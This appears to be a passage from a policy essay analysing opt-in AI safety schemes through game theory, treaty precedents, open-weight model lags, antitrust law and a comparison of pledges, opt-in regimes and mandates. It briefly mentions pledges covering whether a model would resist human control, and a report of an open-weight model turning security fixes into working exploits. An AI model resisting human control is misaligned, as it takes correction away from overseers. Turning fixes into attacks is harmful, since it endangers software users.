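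The original group of five could have lost two members and carried on. The group in the larger industry could not lose any, because members in this example tolerate only two outsiders, however many developers there are. The clause would also have to be set at five, which gives every willing developer a veto. A member could use this power without leaving, as critics feared the SEC's investment banks and Australia's supermarkets would.

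A larger inducement would let the scheme survive one departure. If membership were worth 35, the four remaining members would still gain 1 each, but a second departure would end the scheme. Reducing the 8 that members lose to a faster outsider would also help, for example by having the agency test models in days instead of months.

### If outsiders gain what members lose

The example leaves out the outsider's gain, which could overturn the result. If members lose customers to an outsider, the outsider presumably gains some of what they lose. When one developer leaves the group of five, the other four lose 8 each, or 32 in total. If the leaver captures all of that, it gets 32 outside and only 20 inside, so it leaves. The group stays together only if a leaver would capture less than 62.5 percent of what the others lose.

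With full capture, each developer is better off by 12 if it stays outside the scheme, whatever the others do, even though all five would rather everyone joined than no one did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the real companies. The original example is closer to an assurance game, in which each player will cooperate if it can trust the others to.

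The right minimum-participation clause depends on which game the developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a clause requiring three members would probably attract only three. Each member would gain 4 and each of the two outsiders would gain 24, so every developer would want to be one of the outsiders. A clause requiring all five would do better, provided that the duties lapse as soon as anyone leaves. No developer could then stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, because the others would be bound only while it was a member, but every developer would again have a veto.

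Some evidence supports the more hopeful version. Felstead quotes an essay in which Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." A player in an assurance game would promise this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise and then defect. Anthropic's pause in general releases, which began on November 30, may be better evidence if it becomes clear how many customers its rivals gain.

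The example also treats the developers as identical, although losing the market leader would hurt members more than losing the smallest firm. It leaves out reputation and the possibility that members will punish a defector later. It counts only the developers' profits, so a group could be stable and still do little for public safety.

### What treaties and climate clubs suggest

Governments face a similar problem with environmental treaties, since no court can force a country to join one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the economist Scott Barrett's 1994 model, such a treaty can attract many countries when cooperation achieves little more than they would achieve separately, but only a few sign when it would achieve a great deal more. Opt-in schemes have the same problem with additionality,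 which is a reason to be suspicious of a safety scheme that every developer joins eagerly.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the usual example of a solution. It would take effect only after at least 11 parties had ratified it, and those parties had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, because they made staying out less attractive as more countries joined.

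William Nordhaus proposed something similar for climate change in 2015. Countries in a "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, voluntary agreements without penalties achieved very little, but a fairly small tariff could hold a large club together. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and the most ambitious clubs were hard to sustain.

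A penalty also works in the race example. In both versions of the game, if outsiders lost slightly more than 12 a year, each of the original five would do better by joining, whatever its rivals did. In the seven-developer industry, if outsiders capture nothing, a penalty of 5 would keep the other four in after one departure, because they would lose 4 by staying and 5 by leaving. The penalty only has to reach the companies that might leave, not the two developers that will never join.

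For AI, the natural penalty would be restricted access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes applying it to countries as well, so that a state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI couldn't import the chips. This is close to Nordhaus's club, but a penalty that strong would leave countries, like companies, little choice about joining.

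### How far behind the outsiders are

Any developer can be an outsider, but those that publish their models' weights are the hardest to deal with. The best of these models are close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind.

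The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The other 29 days passed without a better open-weight release. Earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

Other measures give different results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Kimi scored 55 on another index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which it trailed by 64 days in Raschka's comparison. The gap could therefore be anything from almost nothing to several months. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

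These gaps limit how long a scheme can delay its members. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for an 11-week assessment, the time METR spent on its November report, Kimi's weights would have come out 13 days before Fable 5.1. That assumes the assessment began only when the model was ready and that Moonshot didn't slow down as well. A member could avoid much of the delay by letting assessors start during training. But if the duties regularly delay members by more than their lead, the most capable public model may be an unassessed one from a developer outside the scheme.

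Outsiders can also do damage without having the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for no more than about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A scheme that bound every American developer wouldn't have prevented this.

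The scheme may still reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially if only some developers join. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, that the scheme reduces this to 1 percent for members, and that the risks are independent.

- *Nobody joins:* a 41 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.
- *Four join:* 13.5 percent.
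- *All five join:* about 5 percent.

With one outsider, the public faces nearly three times the risk it would under full membership, but the four members still remove about two-thirds of the original risk. The calculation overstates the benefit of partial membership if the outsider takes more risks because its rivals have slowed down. It also doesn't suit a danger that comes from a capability becoming widely available. If an outsider will publish the same capability three months later, members' restraint delays the danger by only three months. That may be long enough to fix the software that the model could attack, but probably not to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

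### A frontier that keeps moving

The companies at the frontier can change faster than a legislature can amend a list of them. A clause that named today's five developers might take effect with three members that were no longer at the frontier. A better clause would copy the Montreal Protocol and require a minimum share as well as a minimum number, such as three developers that together use two-thirds of the computing power in frontier training. An agency could recalculate the share every few months.

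The duties also go out of date quickly. Felstead reports METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. During a two-year revision like the EU Ecolabel's, that length would double six times, a 64-fold increase. The protection that induces developers to join may also lose value. If it were worth 30 when a developer signed but only 15 two years later, members would leave even if every duty were still sensible.

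Having few firms helps with speed. An agency can meet five companies in a week, and each company can see roughly what the others have released. But a small group of firms also has the most to gain from bending the rules in a private meeting, which is one reason agreements among rivals draw scrutiny under competition law.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."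 The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement that day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement to improve more slowly makes a subscription worth less. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they brought the case, Buist v. Anthropic, under section 1 of the Sherman Act and are seeking triple damages. They rely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as a sign of intent.

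The plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies agreed to anything. Several executives have said that slower progress would be good, but they could say so without agreeing to slow down. Still, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the plaintiffs can ask about that work. A lawsuit can also discourage cooperation long before a court decides it.

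Felstead explains why a real pact would be at greater legal risk. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they condemn some outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. Safety might not count as a defense either. In 1978, engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

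Firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating help a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A minimum-participation clause that the developers negotiated among themselves would have the same problem, because it would put in writing that each will hold back if the others do.

A government-run scheme reduces the antitrust risk considerably, because the legislature would write the duties and the clause, and each developer would sign with an agency rather than its rivals. Even the Buist plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or to one company slowing down alone. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at stated thresholds, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy.

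An opt-in regime doesn't get all of that protection, because its members join voluntarily. Felstead considers a related design in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test could still hold back another company's product. An opt-in scheme should therefore tie each duty to the member's own models where it can. The statute should also state that joining and complying don't violate antitrust law.

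Such a clause has a precedent in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defense when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a state dental board that practicing dentists controlled, because the state hadn't actively supervised it. A state AI scheme whose members voted on their own duties could be denied immunity for the same reason.

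Getting the clause through Congress would be difficult. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give AI companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. But *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security, and Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach an exemption to a defense bill. Protecting companies that follow an agency's rules is a much smaller request than letting them agree among themselves on the pace of AI, and a sponsor would have to make that difference clear.

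Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from federal agencies would be useful. One noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought AI developers' incentives were so poor that the government should regulate the developers in advance. Guidance would be quicker than a statute and might be enough for shared testing or warnings about dangerous capabilities. But it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so a developer considering whether to accept a duty to hold back a valuable model would probably want the statute.

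### Pledge, opt-in regime or mandate

| | Pledge | Opt-in binding regime | Mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Whoever signs, often most of the leading companies | Whoever finds the bargain worthwhile | Every company the law can reach |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Usually needs a statute, then time to recruit | Needs a statute and working rules, often years |
| Legal durability | A company can drop it | Lasts while the inducement and exit terms hold members | Lasts until a legislature, court or administration weakens it |
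| Information gained | What companies choose to publish | Detailed records, but only from members | Records from everyone, if the law asks for the right ones |

Pledges are most useful in an emergency, because companies can make them faster than any legislature can act. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment 17 days after Amodei's essay. A pledge can also cover things that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model would resist human control. However, each company should make promises only about its own conduct, because a joint promise to slow down carries the greatest antitrust risk of the three.

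A mandate is by far the best way to deal with a domestic company that refuses to join. If the two holdouts in the race example were American, a mandate would bring everyone's cost down to 10. If they were foreign developers that the law couldn't reach, the other five would still face a cost of 26, but they couldn't respond by leaving. They could instead lobby for repeal or move abroad, so the outsider problem would remain but become political.

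The usual complaint about mandates is that they are slow, and recent experience in Congress supports it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Delays can also continue after a law passes. Khan notes that four years after Congress required companies to report major cyberattacks, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

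An opt-in regime isn't necessarily much faster to set up than a mandatory one. Protection from lawsuits and an antitrust clause both require a statute. Only a scheme built on incentives the government already controls, such as its own purchasing, could start without the legislature. The better argument for an opt-in regime is that regulators can test demanding duties on real models while the companies involved have a reason to cooperate. The regime may also be easier to pass, since a company that doesn't like the terms can stay out.

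An opt-in regime is therefore most attractive as a trial, with the statute setting a date when the duties become compulsory for every frontier developer. Amodei similarly argued for starting with transparency, because rules written too early might burden companies and still miss the real risks, whereas evidence from disclosure could help legislators target those risks later. A trial of binding duties would produce more useful evidence than disclosure alone, because the agency could learn how long each test takes, how often it raises a false alarm, and how developers get around it.

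The date doesn't give developers a reason to join early, because they can wait outside during the trial and comply when they have to. In the seven-developer industry, the four members left after a departure would each lose 4 a year, or 8 over a two-year trial, so they would do better to leave and come back when the mandate began. The statute could reserve something worth more than 8 for developers that stayed in throughout, such as a longer period of legal protection. The volunteers will also tend to be the companies that find the duties easiest, so the agency should expect the others to find the mandate harder than the volunteers found the trial.

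Legislatures also postpone dates, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI. The duties should therefore take effect automatically unless Congress votes to stop them. Companies that had opted in would have some reason to defend the date, because the mandate would bind the rivals that had been undercutting them. State laws should stay in force until the federal duties work, since Khan warns that Congress could otherwise remove the state rules without a working replacement.

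The trial should also be short. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, evidence from a second year may come from models that no longer resemble the ones the mandate has to govern. A one-year trial with five developers might yield only a few assessments of each. That is little evidence for a permanent rule, but more than legislators had when they wrote the current state laws. The agency could also keep revising the tests after the mandate began.
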